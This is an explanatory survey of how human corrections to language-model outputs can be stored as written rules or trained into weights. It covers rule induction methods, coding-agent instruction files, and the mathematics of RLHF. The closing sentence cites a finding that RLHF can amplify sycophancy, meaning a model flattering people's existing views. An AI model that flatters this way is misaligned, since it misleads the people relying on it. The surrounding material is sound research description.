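# Turning human corrections into written rules or into model weights

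## What a correction contains and where its lesson can be stored

People often have to correct the output of large language models, the programs behind chatbots, writing assistants and coding agents. A correction is any human signal that an output should have been different, such as rewriting a draft, complaining about it, throwing it away, or picking the better of two versions. To make the system do better next time, developers can store the lesson in broadly two places. They can write it down as a rule that the system reads while it works, or they can train the model on the corrections until its behaviour changes. Training stores the lesson in the numbers that make up the model, where nobody can read it directly.

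Whether to store a correction's lesson as a written rule or in model weights matters because people are sometimes wrong, and many are wrong in the same way. An editor can delete a bad rule from a list, but can't simply delete a bad habit the model learned in training. However, models don't always follow the rules they are given, and much of what people want from a draft is hard to state as a rule.

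### Choice, reason and scope

A correction can contain a choice of one output over another, the reason for that choice, and its scope, meaning the situations in which the person would want the same thing again. It nearly always contains the choice, but often not the reason or the scope.

In a pairwise choice, a person sees two outputs and picks one. *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato et al., 2025) describes this as a one-bit signal, and a noisy one, since one response rarely beats the other in every respect. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir et al., 2026) points out that the bit records a decision without the reason for it. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) gives the example of a student who picks Brown University over Penn State. The student probably wanted small classes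 and a liberal arts focus. Brown also comes earlier in the alphabet, but people dismiss that explanation without noticing. The standard statistical model for learning from choices treats both explanations as equally plausible.

A rejection gives even less information, because there is no second output to compare the rejected one with. The system has to guess what the person wanted instead.

An edit shows far more about what the person wanted, because it includes their revised text. In *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026) get three training signals from a single edit. The edited text is a target for the model to imitate, the original and edited texts form a pair in which the edited one is preferred, and the amount of change gives a penalty, which is zero if the user left the draft alone. Edits are also free, because people fix drafts for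 their own use, whereas companies usually pay annotators to compare outputs. However, users may stop at good enough, so the edited text can still fall short of what they would have liked best. An edit also comes without its reason. In *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024) treat the preference behind an edit as hidden from the system, and sometimes from the user too. Someone who turns a paragraph into bullet points may always want bullet points, may want them only for notes, or may just have wanted something shorter.

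Only a comment can state the reason for a correction outright, and many comments don't. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, grade comments by whether the user says only that the answer is wrong, says what is wrong with it, or says how to fix it. They planted errors in good answers and had models revise the answers with and without a comment. A small model removed the error 42.7% of the time without a comment and 77.9% of the time with one, while a larger model improved from 86.3% to 95.6%. In real conversations, comments raised the small model's success rate from 26% to 53%, but the automatic grading there agreed only weakly with human graders, so those figures are rough.

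Asking annotators for reasons can add little time. CH-Wang's team had annotators compare two answers and also mark the passages they liked or disliked, with a reason for each. This took 455 seconds per pair, 9% more than the 419 seconds for the comparison alone. The team then had a model revise its answers to address the complaints, and trained it on the revisions. Human judges rated the result above a model trained only on the choices, with Elo scores of 1634 and 1465. The test was small (277 annotated responses, four judges), and the confidence interval for that gap nearly reaches zero.

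The scope of a correction is even harder to determine. When a traveller rejects an itinerary from an AI agent (a model that carries out multi-step tasks), the lesson may apply to that session, that traveller, similar travellers or everyone. *Agentic Memory Management Is the Next Frontier of Information Retrieval* (Ai, 2026) raises this problem and warns that misjudging the scope can spread one person's preference to other people's agents. The problem is common. For example, a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then objects that it should be vegan has corrected the answer only for themselves. When Don-Yehiya and colleagues had a model sort real feedback, it judged that 47.9% should apply to every user with the same question. A human reviewer agreed with 86.1% of a sample of the model's judgments.

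Applying a correction's lesson at the wrong scope can be worse than learning nothing. Gao and colleagues simulated a user who wanted different kinds of summary for news articles, encyclopedia pages and film reviews. Two systems reduced the user's edits to one general description of taste, and their summaries needed about 65,000 and 58,000 token changes over 200 documents (a token is a word or piece of a word). Summaries from a system that learned nothing needed about 48,000. The single description did help on a second task, email writing, so the damage depends on how much the person's wishes vary from case to case.

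### Prompts, weights and fine-tuning

A language model produces text that depends on the text it receives and on its weights, the numbers inside the model that training adjusts. Even a small model has billions of weights. The text it receives for a task is the prompt, which contains the user's request and anything the developer adds, such as standing instructions, a document or a list of rules. The context window is the most text the model can take in at once.

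Text in the context window doesn't change the model's weights, so it is lost when the task ends unless it is saved elsewhere. Ai therefore describes the context window as the place where an agent uses its memory, not as the memory itself. A lesson kept as text has to be stored in a file, and software has to copy it into the prompt whenever it might matter. *Route to Remember* (2026), a study of where agents should keep what they know about a user, counts this as overhead on every turn.

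Fine-tuning changes a model's weights. Developers first train the model on an enormous body of text, then fine-tune it on a much smaller, specially prepared set. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) puts the computing power for this later stage below 10% of the training total in every case it compares. Preference training is a form of fine-tuning that uses people's choices to make the kinds of outputs they preferred more likely. Even so, retraining a model for every user and every correction is rarely feasible, in Ai's judgement, so what an agent learns after its release often depends on what it writes down.

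### Two questions, four routes

Comparisons of the options usually contrast storing a lesson as text with storing it in weights. *MAPLE* (2026), a design for agents that remember their users, gives a typical example. A user can see, change or delete a stored note such as "prefers code examples over prose explanations". If the same preference is stored in the weights, the behaviour feels native, but the user can no longer see where it comes from.

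This contrast merges the question of whether a person or machine ever puts the lesson into words with the question of where the lesson is stored. The answer to one doesn't determine the answer to the other. A folder of old drafts with the editors' changes is text that anyone can open, but it doesn't state what the changes were for. A company can also write out its rules, train a model to follow them, and then run the model without the rules. Combining the possible answers gives four routes.

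| Route | Does anyone put the lesson into words? | Where the lesson ends up | What a person can read afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices trained into weights | No | Weights | The old choices, if someone saved them |
| Rules kept as text | Yes | Text outside the model | The rules now in use |
| Rules written, then trained into weights | Yes | Weights | The rules that went into the training |
| Raw past cases, with no rule drawn from them | No | Text outside the model | The cases |

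Ordinary preference training uses people's choices to adjust model weights, and Clifford and colleagues stress how hard the result is to audit. *TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) instead keeps rules as text. When a user corrects a coding agent, the system writes down the behaviour the user asked for, along with its scope, conditions and exceptions, and does not change the weights. Storing corrections as text does not ensure that agents follow them. When Zhou, Guo and colleagues gave agents a widely used memory tool filled with past corrections, the agents still violated 57.5% of the preferences that applied to new tasks.

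Constitutional AI, which trains a model using a written list of principles, is the best-known case of rules that end up in weights. In a related approach, *Route to Remember* moves an agent's notes about its user into weights by training a model to answer without them. The trained memory lost facts as they aged and could not be used to detect when a fact had never been recorded. The proposed remedy is to generate an answer from the weights and then check it against the notes.

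Storing raw cases is a separate route from storing written rules, though the two are easy to confuse. The survey *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes raw cases from the strategies that a system distils from them, and warns that raw cases can be noisy and bound to their original context. Gao's team compared the two approaches. One system wrote a short description of the user's preference after each sufficiently large edit, and later looked up the descriptions from similar documents. Another looked up the edits themselves. On summaries, the simulated user made 48,000 token changes in total with no learning, about 38,600 with raw edits and about 33,000 with descriptions. On emails, the best system with descriptions needed about 8,400, while raw edits needed roughly 31,000, about as many as no learning. However, the simulated user worked from preferences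 that the researchers had written in words, such as "bullet points, parallel structure, brief", so the test strongly favoured a method that puts preferences into words. Real tastes may be harder to reduce to a phrase.

### An invented example: the leaflet editors

Suppose a company that sells cleaning products uses an AI assistant to draft its leaflets, and 100 editors correct the drafts. They shorten the text and restore in full any safety warnings the assistant has trimmed. Seventy of them also treat a preposition at the end of a sentence as an error, so they change "Open a window in the room you are working in" to "Open a window in the room in which you are working".

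Those 70 editors are enforcing a prohibition that usage authorities reject. In *Ending a Sentence with a Preposition*, the Merriam-Webster editor Brewster says a preposition is a perfectly appropriate word to end a sentence with, and traces the ban to an essay that the poet John Dryden wrote in 1672. OPB's *Merriam-Webster says you can end a sentence with a preposition* (2024) quotes the dictionary's view that experts had largely abandoned the idea by the early 20th century. But Garner complains in *Garner’s Usage Tip of the Day* that such superstitions keep a firm grip on the average writer and that schools pass them on. So the example contains a shared error, a mistake that many of the people giving corrections make in the same direction, and a majority vote among the editors would confirm it.

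People move prepositions from the end of a sentence for different reasons. Philip Taylor, a reader commenting on *Final prepositions again* (2025), a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, agreed that a final preposition breaks no rule but still found the alternative "infinitely more pleasing to the ear". The linguist Mark Liberman replied that Taylor had internalized the ban on final prepositions. Whichever of them is right, an edit by Taylor would look the same as one by someone who believes in the rule.

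If the company trains on choices, each edit becomes a pair with the editor's text as the preferred version, and training shifts the weights toward shorter text, full warnings and "in which". The system contains no written rule about prepositions. The model may also become more formal in general, which no editor asked for, because the pairs also fit a general preference for formal phrasing.

If the company keeps rules as text, the file might look like this:

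- Cut whatever the customer does not need.
- Give safety warnings in full, even if the leaflet gets longer.
- Do not end a sentence with a preposition.

An editor with a decent usage guide can delete the last line, and the model will no longer receive it from the next draft on. But someone has to notice it first, and all three lines look equally authoritative. The file has no record of the 30 editors who left such sentences alone.

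The company could also write the same three rules and then train the model on them. People could still read the file, but deleting the preposition rule from it after training would not change the model.

A store of raw cases keeps each draft next to its edited version. For a new leaflet, software finds the most similar stored cases and puts them into the prompt. If five of those cases had drafts with a sentence ending in a preposition, three or four on average would show the "fix", and the model would probably copy it. There is no single line to delete, so someone would have to spot the pattern across the cases and then clean them up one at a time.

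Four tests show what the choice between the routes affects. Auditability is how well a person can tell, by inspecting the system, what it learned from the corrections and what it will do as a result. Generalization is how well a lesson carries over to cases that nobody corrected, without spreading to cases where it doesn't belong. The third test is what the system does when lessons or people conflict, as brevity and full warnings do in the leaflets. Entrenchment happens when a shared error, like the ban on final prepositions, becomes a rule or trained habit that resists later correction.

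## How corrections are turned into written rules

Many software teams turn corrections into rules by hand. A company with thousands of stored corrections will probably have a language model draft the rules instead. A model can produce a plausible rule for almost any correction, but the rule may have nothing to do with why the person made the correction. Rule induction methods, which derive general written rules from particular corrections, therefore check the proposed rules against the corrections and discard the rules that don't help.

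### Inverse Constitutional AI: rules from choices

Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, ran Constitutional AI in reverse. They started from choices that people had already made between pairs of outputs, and looked for a short list of principles, called a constitution, that would explain them. A constitution explains the choices well if an LLM that judges the same pairs by it picks the same winners:

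$$\max_{c}\ \text{agreement}\big(p_o,\ p_M(c)\big) \quad \text{subject to } |c| \le n$$

Here $p_o$ stands for the original choices, $c$ for the constitution, and $p_M(c)$ for the choices model $M$ makes with the constitution in its prompt. Agreement is the percentage of pairs on which the two sets of choices match. The cap of $n$ principles keeps the constitution short enough to read and stops it from becoming a list with one principle per pair.

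The algorithm, ICAI for short, has five steps:

1. Generate. An LLM reads one pair together with the person's choice and proposes principles that could explain it, such as "select the more polite output". It repeats this for every pair, by default with two different prompts, which gives a large pile of candidates.
2. Cluster. Many candidates are near-duplicates. Software converts each one into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning (an embedding) and groups the candidates whose numbers lie close together.
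3. Subsample. The algorithm keeps one random candidate from each group and drops the rest.
4. Test. For every remaining principle and every pair, an LLM decides whether the principle favours the first output, the second or neither. The algorithm then counts how often each principle was right about the person's choice, wrong about it, or irrelevant.
5. Filter. The algorithm drops principles that don't help to reproduce the choices, and by default also those that bear on fewer than 10% of the pairs. It ranks the others by right answers minus wrong ones and keeps the top $n$.

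The test scores each principle separately, although the objective applies to the whole list. Two overlapping principles can both score well and take up two places on it, so there is an optional last round of clustering to keep the list varied.

In the leaflet example, the preposition rule's score would depend on how the company collected its corrections. Suppose each of the 100 editors corrects one draft in which a sentence ends with a preposition. Seventy rewrite the sentence and 30 leave it alone. In those 30 drafts, the sentence appears in both the original and the corrected version, so the test counts the rule as irrelevant, and the rule scores 70 right and none wrong. If the company had instead shown the editors both wordings and asked them to choose, the 30 could have picked the original, and the rule would score 70 right and 30 wrong. The rule would probably be kept either way, but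 only the second score shows that some editors disagreed with it.

Findeis and colleagues used AlpacaEval, a set of 648 answer pairs with choices by four annotators, to test whether induced principles carry real information. An LLM judge with no constitution already agrees with the annotators' majority most of the time, so a high score on the original data would prove little. The team therefore flipped the data so that the answer people had rejected counted as the winner. ICAI induced a constitution from 65 flipped pairs, and GPT-4o used it to judge 65 other flipped pairs. Findeis and colleagues report that GPT-4o agreed with the flipped choices 66% of the time, against 27% for an LLM judge without the constitution. With 324 pairs for induction and 324 for testing, the figures were 61% and 34%.

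The constitutions moved the model far from its default judgments, but they lost information. Reversing every verdict of the default annotator would have scored about 73% on the small sample and 66% on the large one, better than the written principles did. The result also depended on which model applied the constitutions. GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older and weaker model, stayed at chance with the same constitutions that worked for GPT-4o. Anthropic's Claude models did better than GPT-3.5-Turbo but worse than GPT-4o.

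Testing and filtering were the most important steps. When the team removed them, scores fell on every dataset, and on the flipped data the untested principles did no better than chance. Removing duplicates had mixed effects. Repeating a principle sometimes helped, perhaps because a rule that went against the model's own preference had to be stated several times to override it.

ICAI can work from very few choices. It wrote a three-principle constitution for each of two users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, using 9 choices from one user and 12 from the other. Each constitution helped the LLM predict its own user's choices but worked poorly for the other user. However, the test used the same choices that had produced the constitutions, so some of the fit may be accidental.

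None of this shows that the people who made the choices had the principles in mind. Findeis and colleagues stress that quite different constitutions can fit the same data equally well, which is the same problem as with the student who chose Brown over Penn State. Still, a principle that fits is worth knowing even if nobody followed it on purpose. ICAI has revealed some unflattering ones, such as a preference for overlong answers.

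The algorithm's weakest point is its first step, because later steps only select among the candidates it produces. In *Decoding Human Preferences in Alignment*, Henneking and Beger (2025) ran ICAI, and one of the resulting principles was to select the response that engages with the user's interest in Sahawiq, a hot sauce. They changed the prompt to ask for more general principles and took the candidate closest to the centre of each group instead of a random one. In a second version, they first grouped pairs that seemed to differ in the same way, then had the LLM propose principles from three pairs at a time.

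Agreement rose from 92% to at most 94% on data that Henneking and Beger had built from known principles, from 71.2% to 76.2% on a filtered dataset where one answer in each pair was clearly better, and only from 60.65% to 60.75% on ordinary human choices about harmless answers. As a control, they also gave the judge an irrelevant constitution, with principles such as preferring cats to dogs. It scored 56.6% on the ordinary choices, about four percentage points below the induced principles. The two answers in the ordinary pairs often differ only subtly, and even people find it hard to guess which one the annotator preferred.

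A constitution that predicts choices may also fail to improve what a model writes. Henneking and Beger put their induced principles into the prompt of a small Llama model and compared its answers with and without them. The answers written with the principles won 46.7% of the comparisons, with a standard error of about five points, so the principles had no visible benefit.

### Rules from edits

When the correction is an edit, a model can write rules by comparing the draft with the person's own text. Shashidhar, Chinta and colleagues (2024) used this kind of comparison in *Unsupervised Human Preference Learning*. A large model first drafted an email, article or product review from a few bullet points, without any information about the author. It then compared its draft with the author's real text and wrote rules that would remove the differences. The researchers then trained a small model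 to predict such rules for new tasks, and the large model followed them.

Human judges preferred the rule-based system's text to that of a small model fine-tuned directly on the authors' texts in 92.2% of comparisons. The comparison was uneven, because a much larger model wrote the final text in the rule-based system, while the fine-tuned small model wrote its own. In a more informative test, Shashidhar and colleagues kept the large model and changed only how the rules were derived, using the author's text alone instead of comparing it with a draft. An LLM judge preferred the rules that came from comparing the two 63.4% of the time, but human judges did so only 52.0% of the time. The difference between draft and final text therefore added little that people could notice, though it seems like the most valuable part of an edit.

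### Multi-Agent Constitution Learning: rules from marked errors

When the data show exactly what a model got wrong, software can aim each rule at a particular kind of error. Thareja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tried this on privacy tagging with a method called *MAC* (Multi-Agent Constitution Learning). The model's task is to mark every phrase in a document that counts as private. The data include the right answers, so each phrase the model misses or marks by mistake serves as a correction.

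MAC uses four LLM agents and starts with an empty constitution, which is its set of written rules. An annotator agent marks the private phrases in a batch of eight documents, following the current rules. Software compares the result with the labels and lists the errors. A decision agent reads the errors and the rules, then chooses whether to add, edit or remove a rule, and gives a reason. A third agent writes any new rule, and a fourth makes any edit. The annotator then marks the same eight documents again using the changed constitution. If its score improves, the change stays. If not, the agents try again a few times, and if no attempt improves the score, they leave the constitution as it was.

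With only eight documents, a rule can raise the score by luck. To guard against this, MAC periodically scores the constitution on a separate set of 16 documents and returns the version that scored highest on that set.

A typical rule learned from court documents is to mark specific dates of personal events such as births and deaths, but not vague references such as "on a day in June". The quality of the rules depends heavily on the model that writes them. The smallest model tested, with 3 billion weights, produced three rules for legal texts, all about dates, while a model with 14 billion weights produced 15.

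Writing one rule at a time, as MAC does, seems to work better than rewriting instructions freely. Thareja and colleagues compared MAC with GEPA and MIPRO, which let an LLM revise a whole prompt, across three kinds of document and three model sizes. MAC scored higher than both in eight of the nine combinations. The exception was the 3B model on medical texts, which had 49 fine-grained types of private information. The small model may have been unable to diagnose its own errors there.

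The more important comparison for this subject is with methods that adjust weights. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate the correct answers. GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, has the model try each document eight times and shifts its weights toward the attempts that scored best. The results below are F1 scores on legal texts with the 3B model. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of marked phrases that are private) and recall (the share of private phrases that the model marked).

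| Method | What it changes | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAC | Rules | 64.3 | 25.0 | 36.0 |
| GRPO | Weights | 64.6 | 28.6 | 39.7 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Weights | 78.7 | 44.2 | 56.6 |
| MAC+ | Rules and weights | 75.9 | 48.3 | 59.0 |

With rules alone, the model came last and found only a quarter of the private phrases. The winner, MAC+, is a version of MAC whose agents were fine-tuned on records of a 14B model doing the same jobs. The fine-tuning covered the annotator as well as the agents that write rules, and it raised the annotator's own F1 from 32.9 to 59.0, so the MAC+ result doesn't show that text beats weights. In its favour, the training records came from medical and financial documents, so the weights had no chance to absorb the legal ones.

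The gap between MAC+ and ordinary fine-tuning is also too small to be reliable, given that there were only 16 test documents. Elsewhere in the same study, what appears to be an identical setup (the 3B model, legal texts, rules only) scored 38.8 and 42.6 instead of 36.0, so differences of several points can come from chance. It is safer to conclude that fine-tuning beat rules alone by about 20 points on this small model. Larger models benefited more from rules. With MAC's rules and no training, the 14B model reached 67.3 on the legal texts, although the comparison doesn't include a fine-tuned 14B model.

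Thareja and colleagues also tested a variant called reMAC, which combines rules with raw past cases. For each new document, it adds up to five labelled training documents, chosen at random or by similarity, to the prompt alongside the rules. The gains were often large. Five similar documents raised the 14B model's score on medical texts from 16.3 to 49.6. They raised the 3B model's score on legal texts from 42.6 to 58.2, about as good as fine-tuning, without changing the weights. But eight of the 54 combinations of document type, model, selection method and number of examples (one, three or five) scored below the rules alone, mostly on financial texts. The researchers never tested the examples without the rules, so the results can't show how much the rules still contributed once examples were added.

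In the user-edit experiments by Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, written descriptions did better than raw edits. The reMAC results suggest that a developer can use both. Medical privacy in particular seems to involve many distinctions that a few examples convey better than a sentence does.

### RIMRULE: when a rule is worth its length

ICAI and MAC both limit the number of rules, but neither penalizes a long rule more than a short one. *RIMRULE* (Gao, Yao and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents that use software tools such as databases and search functions. It learns rules by comparing an agent's failed attempts with correct ones, not from people's comments, but its method for deciding which rules to keep would work with rules from either source.

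One question in RIMRULE's tests asked for the maternal grandfather of Viacheslav I of Kiev. The agent asked its genealogy tool for the maternal grandfather directly, and the tool replied "no data found". Using the correct attempt, an LLM worked out what had gone wrong and proposed a rule that, for questions about family relationships like this one, the agent should first find the people in between. Here, it should look up the mother and then her father. RIMRULE adds such a rule to its pool only if the rule improves the agent's performance on the question that led to it.

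This leaves a pool with a lot of overlap. To thin it out, RIMRULE uses the minimum description length principle. Imagine having to send somebody the rules together with a record of which failures they fix. The best set of rules is the one that makes the whole message shortest. Too many rules make the first part long, while rules that work only some of the time make the second part long, because the record becomes less predictable. For a set of rules $H$, the total is

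$$\alpha \sum_{r \in H} \ell(r)\ -\ \left[\,k \ln \frac{k}{n} + (n-k) \ln \frac{n-k}{n}\,\right]$$

where $\ell(r)$ is the length of rule $r$, $\alpha$ is the price per unit of length, $n$ is the number of failures and $k$ is how many of them the rules correct. RIMRULE measures length on a standardized version of each rule, built from a fixed vocabulary, so that wordy phrasing doesn't count against it. It then goes through the rules and tries two changes on each: deleting the rule, or widening it from one tool to a whole category of tools. It accepts a change only if the total falls.

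Suppose there are 100 failures and the current rules correct 80 of them, which makes the second part of the formula 50.0. Deleting one rule would leave 77 corrected and raise the second part to 53.9, an increase of 3.9. If that rule is eight units long and the penalty is 0.25 per unit, deleting it would reduce the length penalty by only 2.0, so the rule stays. If other rules already corrected the same three failures, deleting it would still reduce the penalty by 2.0 but leave the second part at 50.0, so the rule would be removed.

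The formula rewards predictable results, so a set of rules that corrects 20 failures out of 100 gets the same 50.0 as one that corrects 80. When a set corrects fewer than half of the failures, deleting a useful rule would actually improve the total. Gao, Yao and colleagues acknowledge that correcting nothing at all would minimize the second part of the formula, but they argue that the search never reaches that point because it starts with rules that already perform well and moves in small steps. Anyone who applied the formula to a weak set of rules would need to check that this still holds.

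On ToolHop, a set of questions that take several tool calls to answer, a small Llama model got 26.5% right without rules and 27.6% with all 72 proposed rules. Pruning the rules by checking them against actual failures left 67 and raised accuracy to 31.1%. On a second benchmark, BFCL, the model got 50.1% without rules, 54.8% with all 151, and 56.6% with the 121 left after pruning. When an LLM merged the rules by its own judgement instead, accuracy was 27.5% on ToolHop and 52.1% on BFCL, no better than with all the proposed rules.

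Rules also carried over from one model to another, with one small exception. Rules learned from the small Llama model's failures raised GPT-4o's score on BFCL from 71.6% to 75.6% but lowered its score on ToolHop from 58.1% to 57.4%.

On ToolHop questions about tools in the training data, fine-tuning the same Llama model scored 43.8%, compared with 31.1% for the rules. On questions about tools not in the training data, the rules scored higher, with 43.1% against 38.5%. On BFCL, fine-tuning scored higher for both kinds of tools. Adding rules to the fine-tuned model raised its score in all four cases, by 3.6 to 6.6 points. The test sets were fairly small (121 questions for ToolHop), but these consistent gains suggest that rules can repair errors that fine-tuning leaves behind.

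Another method is to fit a statistical model first and then put it into words. Wang (2026), in *From Task Supervision to Natural-Language Rules through Global Explanation Spaces*, learned from recorded customer-service chats which points a reply should emphasize in each situation, reduced the result to a small decision tree, and wrote its seven branches as conditional rules. An LLM given these rules succeeded in 29 of 30 conversations, compared with 28 when given a basic prompt. The same LLM judged the conversations. Earlier wordings of the rules had done worse than the basic prompt, so phrasing matters a lot even when the underlying pattern is sound.

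### Rules in coding tools

Most written rules that AI agents follow today probably come from a simpler process than any of these. Programmers who use coding agents keep an instruction file in the project and add a line to it when the agent makes a mistake it might repeat.

*Self-Improving AI Coding Agents Through Accumulated Behavioral Rules* (Aggarwal and Ghalaty, 2026) describes a team that routinely turns corrections into written rules. The agent writes code and goes through a checklist, and a human reviewer comments on the result. When a comment is accepted, the engineer who received it decides whether the same mistake could plausibly happen in a different context. If so, the engineer writes a rule, which the agent reads at the start of every later session. Changes to the rules file go through the same review as changes to the code.

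The rules follow a template that includes the parts of a correction that are usually lost. For example, one rule's scope is new connections between the company's internal services. It requires the programmer to add each connection to a list of approved addresses, because otherwise a security check will fail when the program runs. The rule also has a date and a reference to the review comment that prompted it, so anyone who doubts it later can look up where it came from.

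Over four weeks and 11 working sessions, the file grew from 5 general rules to 18, along with more detailed coding standards. Only 7 of the 18 rules came from human reviewers. Another 4 came from automated review programs, 4 from the agent's own analysis, and 3 from failures in running software.

Aggarwal and Ghalaty followed nine kinds of mistake after the team had written a rule against each, and found no repeats in 74 "exposures". This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because 74 matches a count of every session after each rule was introduced, whether or not the agent did anything in it that could have led to the mistake. Only 4 of the 11 sessions were mainly for writing code. There was also no comparison group without rules, so we don't know how often the mistakes would have recurred anyway. Aggarwal and Ghalaty present the result as an observation, not as proof that the rules worked.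 In tests by Zhou, Guo and colleagues, agents with stored corrections still violated more than half of the preferences that applied, which is another reason for caution.

A reviewer noticed one contradiction between rules. An early rule required the agent to close every object of a certain type after use, and a later one forbade closing a particular kind of object that the framework manages itself. The team narrowed the first rule. Apart from such refinements, the team keeps its rules and lets the file grow. Aggarwal and Ghalaty make this a design principle, although RIMRULE's pruning results suggest doing the opposite. The file was only about 4,800 words, so the study couldn't show what happens when it gets long.

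The makers of coding agents have built similar files into their products. *How Claude remembers your project*, a page in Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent Claude Code, describes two kinds. People write CLAUDE.md files, which hold instructions for a project, a person or an organization. Claude writes the other kind, notes called auto memory. Anthropic advises people to add to CLAUDE.md when Claude makes the same mistake a second time, when a code review catches something Claude should have known, or when they type the same correction they typed last time.

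As of November 2026, auto memory has four categories of note, and one of them, "feedback", holds corrections from users and approaches they confirm. Claude decides what to save. At the start of each session, it receives an index of its notes, up to 200 lines or 25 kilobytes, and opens the detailed files when it needs them. The notes are plain text that the user can edit or delete. Anthropic recommends keeping a CLAUDE.md file under 200 lines, because Claude follows longer files less well. It also warns that Claude treats all of these files as context and may not comply with them. For anything that must happen every time, it recommends hooks, which are small programs that run at set moments regardless of what Claude does.

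OpenAI separates the two kinds of file more sharply. Its coding agent Codex can generate memory files from earlier conversations, but as of May 2026 the feature was off by default. In *Memories*, OpenAI tells teams to keep required rules in AGENTS.md, an instruction file that people write, or in other documentation stored with the code. The generated files include supporting evidence from the earlier conversations. Users can inspect these files, but OpenAI advises against relying on manual edits as the main way to control them.

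Recording reasons is less firmly built into these tools than into Aggarwal and Ghalaty's template. A programmer's guide, *How Claude Code Uses CLAUDE.md and Memory* (2025), recommends storing the reason next to any important decision. If an instruction to use a certain format for error messages comes with a note that other programs read the error code and the message is only for display, a later reader can judge whether the instruction still makes sense after something changes. Claude Code's automatic check for overlong files likewise proposes keeping reasons and cutting what Claude could work out from the code.

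Claude Code doesn't require a rule to include a reason. In separate rule files, the only labelled field it reads is the one listing the files a rule applies to, and it removes the whole block of fields before the model sees the rule. Anthropic suggests using hidden comments in CLAUDE.md for notes to human maintainers, and Claude Code removes those too. A team that records its reasons in a field or a comment will have them when it reviews the rules, but Claude will normally receive only the instruction.

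## How preference training folds corrections into weights

Preference training adjusts a model's weights to fit people's choices, without written rules. In its best-known version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a reward model to predict people's choices by scoring outputs. They then adjust the language model so that its outputs score higher.

OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, set the pattern for preference training. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how the team hired 40 contractors, who first wrote example answers, and fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts with such answers. The contractors then ranked the model's outputs on 33,000 prompts, and the team trained a reward model on the rankings. Finally, the language model answered 31,000 prompts without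 human labels, the reward model scored the answers, and the software adjusted the language model's weights to raise the scores. The contractors preferred a model with 1.3 billion weights trained this way to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. Ouyang and colleagues note that the model had learned the preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and researchers.

### From choices to scores

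Most reward models use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. It assumes that every output has a hidden score $r$, and that people choose the higher-scoring of two outputs more often the further apart the scores are:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Suppose the leaflet company shows its 100 editors two versions of a sentence, and 70% prefer version A, the one with "in which". The gap in reward that predicts this split is

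$$r_A - r_B = \ln\frac{0.7}{0.3} \approx 0.85$$

Training reaches this gap through small adjustments. Each choice pushes the gap toward the winner by an amount equal to the probability that the reward model had given to the other outcome, so a choice has more effect when the model had considered it unlikely. At a gap of 0.85, the 70 editors each push it up by 0.3 and the other 30 each push it down by 0.7. Both sides add up to 21, so the gap stays where it is.

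The balance depends on hearing from the 30. If the company learns only from edits, they drop out of the data, as they did in the ICAI example. That leaves 70 pairs in favour of "in which" and none against, so the gap keeps growing for as long as training continues. In practice, training is short. Lambert (2025) says in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that developers usually go through the data only once when training a reward model, to avoid overfitting.

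The reward model is usually a language model with an added layer that outputs a single number. It can't store a separate score gap for every pair it was trained on, so it learns which features preferred texts tend to have and uses them to score texts that nobody has compared.

A reward model's scores have no fixed zero. Adding 10 points to every possible answer to a prompt would not change the model's predictions about which answers people would choose. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, therefore warns against treating a reward model as an absolute measuring device. A high score for a leaflet means that people would probably choose it over other drafts of the same leaflet, but all of the drafts might be bad.

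### Reward and distance from the starting model

Developers don't simply push the reward as high as it will go. The reward model is accurate only for outputs similar to those it was trained on, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, explain, and a model that chases reward alone can end up giving the same few high-scoring answers to everything. The usual objective therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

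$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is an output, $\pi_0$ gives the starting model's probability for each output, and $\pi$ gives the trained model's. The first term is the average reward. The KL divergence in the second term measures how far the probabilities have moved. It is the average of $\ln(\pi/\pi_0)$ over the trained model's outputs, and it is zero if the probabilities haven't changed.

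In this formula, $\beta$ is the optimization pressure. A larger $\beta$ makes the penalty smaller and lets the model move further toward high reward. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) uses $\beta$ this way. Many other papers, including the one by Rafailov and colleagues, use $\beta$ for the inverse, so in those papers a large $\beta$ keeps the model close to where it started.

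The objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\ \pi_0(y \mid x)\ e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

The ideal trained model multiplies each output's starting probability by the exponential of $\beta$ times the output's reward. $Z(x)$ then rescales the results so they add up to 1.

To see what $\beta$ does, suppose the assistant can write the leaflet sentence in only two ways and starts out using "in which" 10% of the time. With a reward gap of 0.85, training multiplies the odds of "in which" by $(7/3)^\beta$. Its share rises to 21% at $\beta = 1$, 88% at $\beta = 5$, and 99.8% at $\beta = 10$, though the editors are split 70 to 30 in every case. How often the model uses the majority's wording therefore depends on how often it did so before training and on the $\beta$ the developer chooses. Shapira and colleagues prove that the same mechanism can amplify a bias in people's choices.

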